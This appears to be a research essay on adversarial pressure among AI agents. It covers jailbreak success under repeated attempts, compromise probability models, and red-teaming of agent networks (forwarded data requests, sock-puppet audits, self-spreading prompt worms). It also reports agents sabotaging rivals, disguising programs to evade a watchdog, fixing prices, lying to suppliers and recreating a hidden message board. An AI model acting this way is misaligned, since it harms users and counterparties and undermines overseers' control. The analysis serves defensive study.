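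Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting formula. They assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that no attempt has broken is then proportional to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests are very resistant. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces this share to about 40% of its previous value, for example from 30% after 100 attempts to about 12% after 1,000.

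They used 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into the independent-tries formula, was off by 12 points on average. It tended to underestimate success because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a probability of zero, however many more attempts are made. The formula can underestimate the effect of further attempts when it uses rates from small samples, and overestimate it when it uses one average rate for all targets.

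The Beta distribution does not always fit. In the attacks that *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many failed on all 100. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. The disagreement matters most for the requests that never succeeded, because 100 straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of zero, one in a million or even about 3%. The difference between zero and one in a million is crucial for worst-case robustness, but no practical number of random attempts can tell them apart.

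Repetition also magnifies scoring mistakes. If the scoring program mislabels one harmless answer in a hundred as harmful, a hundred attempts will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but a stricter evaluation put the rate at 50%.

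Attempts can also affect one another. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting strangers to email an agent and trick it into revealing a secret. When a batch of emails began with obvious attacks, the agent became more suspicious of the emails that followed, so Irarrázaval had to change the setup to process each email separately. None of the more than 6,000 emails got the agent to reveal the secret.

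Attackers can also learn which jailbreaks work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested attackers who had only weak jailbreaks to choose from. Picking among them at random succeeded about 20% of the time on average across 15 models. Algorithms that used the same jailbreaks but shifted towards those that had been working succeeded about 50% of the time.

### A model of daily compromise

A simple model combines volume and selection. Let N be the number of inputs an agent reads in a day, a the share of them that are adversarial, and q the chance that an adversarial input succeeds. Each input then compromises the agent with probability aq, and if inputs are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a day is

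> 1 − (1 − aq)ᴺ

If a is 0.1%, q is 5% and N is 200, an agent receives an adversarial input about once every five days and has about a 1% chance of being compromised each day. Among a million such agents, about 10,000 would be compromised each day, and any one agent would have a 97% chance of being compromised at least once in a year. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative. Later sections discuss the evidence on a, q and N.

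| Case | a | q | N | Daily chance per agent | Agents compromised per day, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | 5% | 200 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Fewer adversarial inputs | 0.001% | 5% | 200 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Stronger safeguards | 0.1% | 0.01% | 200 | 0.002% | 20 |
| A much busier agent | 0.1% | 5% | 20,000 | 63% | 632,000 |

When the daily chance is small, it is approximately a × q × N, so halving any of the three roughly halves it. Higher volume raises N. Selection raises a when more parties start choosing their inputs, and raises q when they get better at choosing them.

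If harmless inputs never cause a failure, aq is also the average-case failure rate, provided that the "ordinary distribution" includes the adversarial inputs agents actually meet. This complicates the claim that average-case robustness is not enough. If a and q stayed fixed, a developer could measure aq and decide whether the resulting losses were tolerable without considering the worst case. The ecosystem argument therefore requires not only a steady supply of adversarial inputs but also that a or q change in response to the agent, making past failure rates a poor guide to future ones.

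Adaptation by attackers and developers changes q. Suppose an attacker finds a message that works half the time, and others copy it. If q rises from 5% to 50%, the daily chance of compromise in the starting case rises from 1% to about 10%. Developers may then train the model to ignore that message, and q falls until someone finds another. A measured q therefore applies only to the time of measurement and to attackers with a particular budget.

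Averages also don't show how exposure differs between agents. An agent that only reads its own company's files may have a value of a close to zero, while a shopping agent reads strangers' text all day. If all the adversarial inputs in the starting case went to 1% of the agents, about 6,300 agents would be compromised each day instead of 10,000, but each exposed agent would have a 63% chance of being compromised that day.

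Identical copies break the independence assumption in a more dangerous way. If the million agents failed independently, the daily total would nearly always be within about 200 of 9,950, and a company could budget for it much as a bank budgets for card fraud. At the other extreme, every copy responds to an attack the same way, and one attack reaches them all. The long-run average could still be about 10,000 a day, with no compromises on 99 days out of 100 and a million on the other day. Real copies fall in between, because they read different things before the attack arrives and choose their words partly at random.

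Copies also give an attacker more attempts. Suppose a company lets each outside sender contact each of its agents only once, and a typical attack works one time in a thousand. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a different message to each of 1,000 copies has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then switch to another account and try that message on every copy that account has not yet contacted.

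## Adversarial pressure that arises without an attacker

The model of daily compromise takes the share of an agent's inputs that are adversarial, a, as given. If criminals write all the adversarial inputs, operators and police could push a towards zero by catching the criminals and closing their accounts. The ecosystem argument therefore requires some adversarial inputs to come from ordinary business.

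One way to check whether adversarial pressure depends on attackers is to imagine that every malicious person left. People would still want cheap bikes, profitable shops and software in their favourite programming language, and they would still give agents these goals without checking every step. If agents kept receiving adversarial inputs, the pressure would be built into the ecosystem; otherwise, it would be a product of crime.

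The hidden instructions in Magentic Marketplace are not evidence of adversarial pressure that arises without an attacker, because Bansal and colleagues wrote them to imitate dishonest sellers. Such evidence has to come from agents with ordinary instructions.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) meets that condition. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on a shared Python backend, the server side of an application, and told each to migrate it to a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real deployments.

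Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted malicious code, some of it self-replicating, that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent, whose target language was Rust, planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a random, innocent-looking name so that rivals searching for it by name would miss it.

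Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

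The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, but some involved hostile behavior before that. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and negotiated. In many of the successful truces, agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to intervene.

The conflict counts as adversarial pressure without an attacker because no malicious person took part. The researchers created it deliberately, but three employees could easily give contradictory instructions by mistake.

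It is less clear that the agents attacked safeguards. Most of the sabotage was aimed at rivals' work, and agents with full administrator rights had few permission limits to break. The closest case is the Rust agent's disguise. To plan it, the agent had to work out how the watchdog recognised programs and find an output the watchdog would misclassify, which is very small-scale adversarial optimization. The same skill could defeat an operator's monitor. But the watchdog protected one agent's work from another agent, not people from harmful acts as a safeguard does, so the disguise is only indirect evidence that agents would attack safeguards.

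Each agent's own reluctance to do harm was the safeguard that failed. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' administrator rights, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed this against an endless war over the backend. Rivals' interference pushed agents towards such acts. But the rivals were trying to finish their own migrations and had not chosen their actions to make others misbehave, so their interference was a provocation rather than an adversarial input.

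A few of the peaceful endings are harder to classify. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and one reasoning trace included a warning against appearing to be "metric shopping". When the Go and TypeScript agents lost, they conceded and abandoned their users' tasks. The Rust agent had chosen its proposal partly because the others would accept it and probably lose. If giving up a user's task without asking counts as misbehaviour, that proposal was an adversarial input, even though it was polite and ended the fighting.

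Agents can do similar damage without fighting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The agents were only trying to get their jobs to run, but if a person had sent that traffic to overwhelm the system, it would have been a denial-of-service attack.

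An operator could prevent much of this with ordinary engineering, such as giving only one agent write access to the backend or limiting how often each agent may submit a job. These controls don't depend on the agents' values. They are harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies and no single operator controls the shared system.

### Price-fixing

Competition for money gives agents a more lasting reason to influence each other. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. If all sellers have the same costs, each can gain by slightly undercutting the others, so in theory the price falls to cost. Three to eight agents played, each with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit.

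When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid the same wholesale price and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, an agreement that most large economies prohibit between competing companies. A friendly argument like the first-round message tests a safeguard only if the developer has trained the agent to refuse to fix prices. Otherwise, the failure is that the agent never learned to refuse.

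When the agents had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. A price that stays well above cost would indicate collusion, and a filter on messages would not help because the agents would be coordinating without messages.

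### Profit in a simulated market

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer commercial task, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In one set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and soon sold below it.

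The models also lie to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, after failing to get a discount on sodas it was buying for $1.35 each, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

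These quotes fit the definition of an adversarial input, because Opus 5.5 chose figures that would make a supplier charge too little if it believed them. Many human buyers bluff the same way. A supplier's agent that falls for a bluff has bargained badly, which is a much smaller failure than breaking a rule against causing harm.

The most profitable model did not lie at all:

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
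|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

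High profits are therefore possible without deception, at least in this simulation. The table cannot show whether deception raises profits, because the models also differ in skill. Running the same model with and without an effective block on lying could test this. If the honest version earned as much, competition would put little pressure on agents to deceive.

Vending-Bench is only a partial test of whether adversarial pressure arises without malicious people, because its simulation includes suppliers that cheat. Some distrust is therefore reasonable, but the cheating suppliers don't explain why models form cartels with rivals or invent quotes for suppliers that have done nothing wrong.

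The simulation probably overstates how far agents would go in a real market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the management email address as passive, so a model that reported a problem could not expect anyone to act. A real company would also have to worry about courts, regulators and its reputation. Models may also notice that the market is fake. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark from a paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. The model placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. A model that suspects the market is fake might lie more readily because it thinks nobody real will be hurt, or it might behave better because it thinks it is being graded.

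Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* moves the competition into the real world, where AI models devise their own businesses and try to make the most profit. These businesses are still tiny. One, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. As they grow, their correspondence with customers and suppliers could show whether the deception carries over to the real world.

### Training an agent to resist other agents

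Developers might also accidentally make their agents exploitative while trying to protect them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena when Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents. Anderson adds in a footnote that business training also played a part, and that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. If this is right, defending agents against each other can create the adversarial pressure it is meant to counter.

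Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is more cautious. It says that Opus 4.7's training, which focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, so the business training alone might have been responsible. "Contributed to" also allows for other causes. Futurism had already reported a price cartel in February 2026, when the model was Opus 4.6, so unless Opus 4.6 had similar training, Claude was forming cartels before Anthropic introduced that training.

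Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. The model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

These tactics then returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Opus 5 later formed cartels in all six of its Arena games, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve Claude's business skills while keeping it ethical. New training of this kind might explain why these tactics returned, but this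 is a guess.

Removing the old training had drawbacks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam than Opus 4.7 and worse at negotiating with other agents. At maximum reasoning effort, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The gap was much smaller at the lower "high" effort setting, where Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that memory explains part of the difference. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and may have forgotten more.

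Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 before Anthropic added external safeguards. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that the missing resistance training was probably the reason. That would mean a direct trade-off between resisting manipulation and being honest. Establishing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the resistance training and one without, and nobody has published such an experiment. GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that the trade-off, if it exists, is avoidable.

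This case only partly passes the test of removing malicious people. Anthropic presumably taught Claude to resist adversarial agents because it expects people to deploy them. Without malicious people, developers would have less reason to teach that resistance, but just as much reason to teach business skills. The case is also compatible with Pope's point that gradient descent does not work against a developer's alignment technique. Training apparently reinforced whatever earned a good score, including some dishonest habits, but nothing attacked Claude's values during the process. The resulting model then became part of other agents' environment.

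### Selection without intent

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several versions of the law in 2018, including an adversarial one. When someone relies on a measure, others gain a reason to raise it without supplying what it is meant to measure. For example, a buyer's agent that trusts customer reviews gives sellers a reason to fake them.

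*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the idea to systems that affect one another, and argues that such failures are in some senses unavoidable. Its categories fit the later experiments well. The flooded job queue resembles "accidental steering", in which many actions combine to produce an effect nobody chose. The fight over the backend began as a coordination failure and turned into direct hacking, and the invented soda price is a case of "input spoofing".

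The Rust agent and Opus 5.5 both meant to mislead someone. In principle, manipulative messages could also spread without that intent, if agents keep and copy whatever wording works.

Suppose that sellers' agents use many versions of a sales message, and that 1% of the messages contain a phrase that happens to make buyers' agents skip a check. Messages with the phrase lead to a sale 10% of the time, and the rest 5% of the time. After each round, sellers copy messages in proportion to their sales. The odds that a message contains the phrase then follow a simple rule:

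> odds after t rounds = starting odds × (success rate with the phrase ÷ success rate without it)ᵗ

The odds that a message contains the phrase start at 1 to 99 and double each round. After seven rounds, 56% of messages contain it, and after ten rounds, 91% do. If the phrase raised sales only from 5% to 5.5%, it would take about 48 rounds to reach half of the messages. The sellers don't need to know why the phrase works, and each may believe it is just good copy.

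Under the same rule, a market can remove manipulation. If buyers return 60% of what the phrase sells them, its success rate after returns is 4%. The odds then shrink by a fifth each round, and the phrase eventually disappears. This works only if sellers' records include the harm done to buyers. A refund appears in the next month's figures, but a leaked address or a slightly worse bicycle may not.

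Researchers have shown some of the steps in this process separately. In Magentic Marketplace, weaker buying agents sent more money to sellers with fake awards and reviews, so manipulative text can increase sales. Vending-Bench models invent false claims without being told to, so agents can supply the variation. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that hiding duplicate shipments was policy, so an agent can keep a dishonest method for later use.

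Extrapolating from one agent's notes to a whole population is conjecture. None of these experiments let sellers' agents copy each other's successful messages over many rounds and then tested whether the messages that spread most defeated buyers' safeguards. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. It should also let sellers' agents make honest improvements, such as clearer descriptions, because manipulation will spread only if it outperforms those too.

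Attempts to remove bad behaviour might also act as selection. Anderson argues that when operators break up groups of misbehaving agents, the groups that survive will tend to be the more covert and persistent ones. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI cleared a message board that its agents had secretly set up, without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This shows persistence in one case, but not that groups of agents become harder to detect over successive removals.

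### Whether cooperation removes the pressure

Most agents have more to gain from cooperating than from fighting, and newer models seem to be getting better at cooperating. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and discovered 266 security vulnerabilities in open-source software. Mythos 5's truces and Opus 5.5's refusals to collude also suggest improvement, and newer Claude models are better at noticing when a source is lying to them. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the fights and cartels are defects of immature models, which developers will fix as they have fixed earlier defects.

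The turf war supports this view better than the market experiments. The settlement rate rose sharply between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, and if the trend continues, this kind of conflict may become rare. But the three agents in each episode were copies of one model. A compromise that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others, and agents from different developers may find it harder to agree. They also don't always keep their promises, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed when it broke a price agreement.

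Models' behavior in the market simulations has not improved steadily. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Sol also costs about an eighth as much to run as Astra and earns 93% as much. Astra still earns slightly more after fees, but a business that wants the highest return on each dollar it spends on AI would choose Sol, even though it lies.

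Cooperation between agents can also harm their principals or the public. The agents in the Bertrand game cooperated very well, and their customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Training agents to settle disputes may make them more willing to join cartels, while training them to distrust their peers may lead to more turf wars. Anderson expects AI companies to find this balance difficult. Opus 5.5 was a partial success, since it never joined a cartel but still lied to its suppliers.

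## How agent networks spread one attack to many agents

In the model of daily compromise, a successful attack affects only one agent. In a network, the compromised agent keeps writing messages, files and posts that other agents read, and some of these can carry the attack. One success can then raise the share of adversarial inputs, *a*, for agents the attacker has never contacted.

A population of agents can be more vulnerable to attack than its individual members, because agents forward requests and trust claims that other agents seem to support. When an agent rewrites a request in its own words, the next agent can no longer tell who first made it. Near-identical copies of an agent can also fail under the same attack.

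### Four attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting on behalf of a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated them every few minutes so they could act unprompted. They posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history. As safeguards, agents voted on one another's contributions, lost access to some tools if their scores were low, and had to wait 30 minutes between posts.

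To test forwarding, the researchers sent one agent a request for private data from its principal's wallet, framed as a game, with instructions to pass the request on. Each of the six agents in the test group gave up the data, chose a new recipient and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. In total, the agents made over 100 model calls at their principals' expense.

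All six agents forwarded the message, which is some evidence of a high forwarding rate even though the sample is small. If each agent had only a 60% chance of forwarding it, all six would have done so less than 5% of the time. That calculation assumes that the agents acted independently and that there were no earlier failed attempts, and Microsoft Research doesn't say how it chose the six. Each agent also passed the message to only one other, so the test shows that an attack can keep moving along a chain but doesn't show that it can multiply.

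A false accusation spread more widely. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add comments. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, though the original poster wrote 108 of them and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker, and the voting system, one of the platform's safeguards, made the claim more visible.

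In another attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same target about an invented audit, and each named the other two as agents who could confirm it, so a target that tried to check the story would be asking another of the attacker's agents. One target heard from all three within eight seconds, then listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt. Several targets refused, one of them because "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research says that many complied, but gives no rate.

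In the last attack, the attacker used one agent as a go-between, telling it that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message, and over five messages the target disclosed its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact. A filter that searched the target's messages for the attacker's text would have found nothing, because that text never reached the target.

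According to Microsoft Research, testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of these attacks. That claim seems too strong for the forwarded message, since a tester could send it to a single agent and see whether the agent gives up the data. The claim is more convincing for the go-between, whose questionnaire would look like ordinary helpfulness if that agent were tested alone. Even in that attack, the target could have refused to discuss its principal's health with a stranger, which would have stopped it.

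These cases show that such failures can happen on a working platform, but not how often they happen, how current models would perform, or whether a different platform would have the same problems. Even a correct failure rate might not have stayed accurate, because some agents later refused attacks that had worked before.

*Agents of Chaos* reports an exercise with similar limits. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, a command line and a shared chat service. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, repeated defamatory claims to each other and passed on unsafe practices. One agent lost access to its own mail while trying to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. Like other red-teaming, the exercise did not estimate how often failures occur. The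 researchers also went against OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's channels, and humans prompted most of what the agents did. The study is therefore better evidence of what exposed agents can do than of how failures spread without human involvement.

### Self-spreading prompts

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet within hours by exploiting software flaws and weak passwords, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts. A worm that spreads among AI agents can be ordinary text. It can spread only if agents follow instructions in the text they read and write text that other agents will read.

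Early demonstrations were fairly limited. Morris II used an email that made each AI assistant leak data and forward the same instructions. Prompt Infection, an attack described in a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari, spread instructions through direct messages between agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that people had built both attacks by hand and that neither persisted from one session to the next.

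In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that does persist, by getting an OpenClaw agent to write it into a configuration file that the software loads at the start of every session. (This appears to be the work that Microsoft Research cites as *ClawWorm*.) A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the worm, ran its harmful instructions after a restart and then passed it on during a routine conversation. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns. With one attempt, the rate for Kimi K2.5 was 22%.

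When agents recommended a malicious add-on to each other, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 hops out of a possible five. When they had to send the malicious text themselves, they reworded it, the instructions became vaguer, and the average fell to 3.0.

Some agents also spread the worm without carrying out its harmful instructions. Kimi K2.5 carried them out in 48% of trials but passed on the worm in 55%. An operator who monitored only for harmful actions would have missed some of the agents that spread it.

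An attack can also spread through shared files, without agents exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have a private assistant and share ordinary files such as reports and code. An assistant that reads a poisoned file stores the attacker's instructions in its memory and puts them into files it later writes. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sends each new file to the attacker's server, which inserts a clean copy of the instructions so they don't degrade. In simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

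OpenAI has found similar attacks in its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed injections that got agents to copy them into emails and files, with no impact outside simulated tool calls. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker found them during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6, and that in a set-up OpenAI described, the attacker's goals included making the model repeat the injection. This is good evidence that a search can find self-copying text, but weak evidence that such text arises by accident.

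Someone deliberately started the spread in each of these experiments. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) were interested in spread that begins with one agent's mistake, a possibility they raise in connection with OpenAI's secret message boards. They tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. The agents took prohibited actions 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, and 40–95% of the time when they took over work in which another agent had already begun something prohibited. The latter rate was also 5–45 percentage points higher than when a user asked directly for the same harm.

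An agent that rarely starts harmful work may therefore often continue it when another agent has started it. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe work and tested one handover at a time, so they did not show that a natural mistake would spread through a population of agents. If one did spread, it would put pressure on safeguards without an attacker. The original mistake would not be an adversarial input, because nobody selected it, but repeated copying could favour the versions that agents were most willing to continue.

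### Copies that fail together

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and not all be Claude.

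A shared taste in branch names does not prove a shared weakness. But if copies respond to attacks as uniformly as they respond to other prompts, one success tells an attacker a lot about the next target. Suppose the average message in an attacker's collection has a 0.8% chance of working on a copy. If every message has that same chance, beating one copy reveals nothing. But if one message in 100 works 80% of the time and the rest never work, the average is still 0.8%, while a message that has beaten one copy has an 80% chance of beating another. In general, if s is the success rate of a message picked at random, and attempts with the same message are independent,

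> chance of beating a second copy, given success on the first = E[s²] / E[s]

*Share-Borne AI Virus* contains more direct evidence that an attack carries over from one copy of a model to another. In each simulation, all the assistants ran on the same model but had different users, memories and files. When a clean assistant read an infected file, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and essentially every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

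Models differ in how vulnerable they are to the same attack. The version of AgentWorm that agents sent as text succeeded in 96% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5 but only 31% with Kimi K2.5. Mixing models in a network would probably slow such an attack. It would help less against the malicious add-on, which succeeded in at least 53% of trials with every model.

Copies also change how much searching is worthwhile for an attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 4,002 test jobs to develop a working attack on GPT-5.6 Luna. Work on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was spreading from one assistant to a second in about 20% of runs. The finished Luna attack worked with new goals, users and files without further changes.

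If each job cost a dollar (an invented figure), the Luna search would have cost about $4,000. Nobody would spend that much to cheat Rowan over a $65 bike. But if the resulting attack worked on 10,000 shopping agents, it would cost 40 cents per agent. A developer who estimates an attacker's budget from what one agent controls will therefore underestimate it. Better safeguards make the search more expensive, but attackers also stand to gain more from it when many agents use the same model.

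### When an attack keeps spreading

Whether an attack dies out or grows depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects. Call this number R:

> R = c × p × d

Here c is the number of clean agents that an infected agent exposes each day, p is the chance that an exposed agent becomes infected and able to pass the attack on, and d is the number of days before someone cleans the infected agent. If R is below one, each generation of infections is smaller on average than the last. If R is above one, the attack tends to grow until clean agents become scarce, although an outbreak may still die out early by chance.

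Suppose an infected agent exposes five others a day, each exposure works 10% of the time, and operators clean the agent after one day. R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is then 0.5, and one infection leads to an average of two in total, including the first. If cleaning takes four days and nothing else changes, R is 2, and the tenth generation after the first agent contains about 1,000 infections.

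*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt. In its simpler version of the condition, an idea tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/p others. In one run, an enthusiasm for whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 coding agents, which abandoned their assigned work and started writing code for whale translation.

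In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R, the average number of assistants each infected assistant went on to infect, was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on and fell below one as clean assistants ran out. But more than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Networks with a few very well-connected members are especially vulnerable. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in scale-free networks, which have this structure, the contact rate an infection needs to persist falls towards zero. Screening the most widely read files may therefore do more good than giving every file the same light check.

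Zhang and colleagues' projection for OpenClaw is more alarming but less reliable. They multiplied their measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per "interaction cycle", which gave 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent in each cycle. They projected that 37–58% of the population would remain infected even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle. But the five contacts are a guess, and a contact in their trials could involve three attempts at a long conversation, while encounters between strangers' agents may be much shorter.

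An operator can lower any of the three factors. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how often agents can send messages and how many times a message can be forwarded, which would reduce c. But c may be higher than the operator thinks. Wu and colleagues used the default settings of a tool for running coding agents to start two supposedly separate environments, and found that one could read data from the other over a shared network.

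The easiest way to lower p may be to warn agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune, even when they tried to evolve ideas that would overcome the warning. Giving agents tasks also helped, mainly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to spread the idea. Telling agents that messages came from a social network helped too, because it made them more suspicious. When the researchers simulated such a network, their usual method failed to produce an idea that kept spreading, and adding a conventional malicious script brought only moderate success. They call the threat "a real but currently limited risk". Their results are less reassuring about attacks that don't look like self-copying text, such as Microsoft Research's friendly questionnaire.

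Susceptibility also varies between models, and capability alone doesn't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the harmful instructions at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Cleaning an infected agent lowers d only if the agent stays clean. An infected file can reinfect an assistant whose memory has been wiped if the assistant reads it again the next day. Technical barriers can be more dependable. Blocking connections to unknown servers would disable the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but would leave a weaker version that relies on the assistants to copy the text accurately. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely, but Zhang and colleagues found no public configuration that enabled the controls needed to break the infection cycle.

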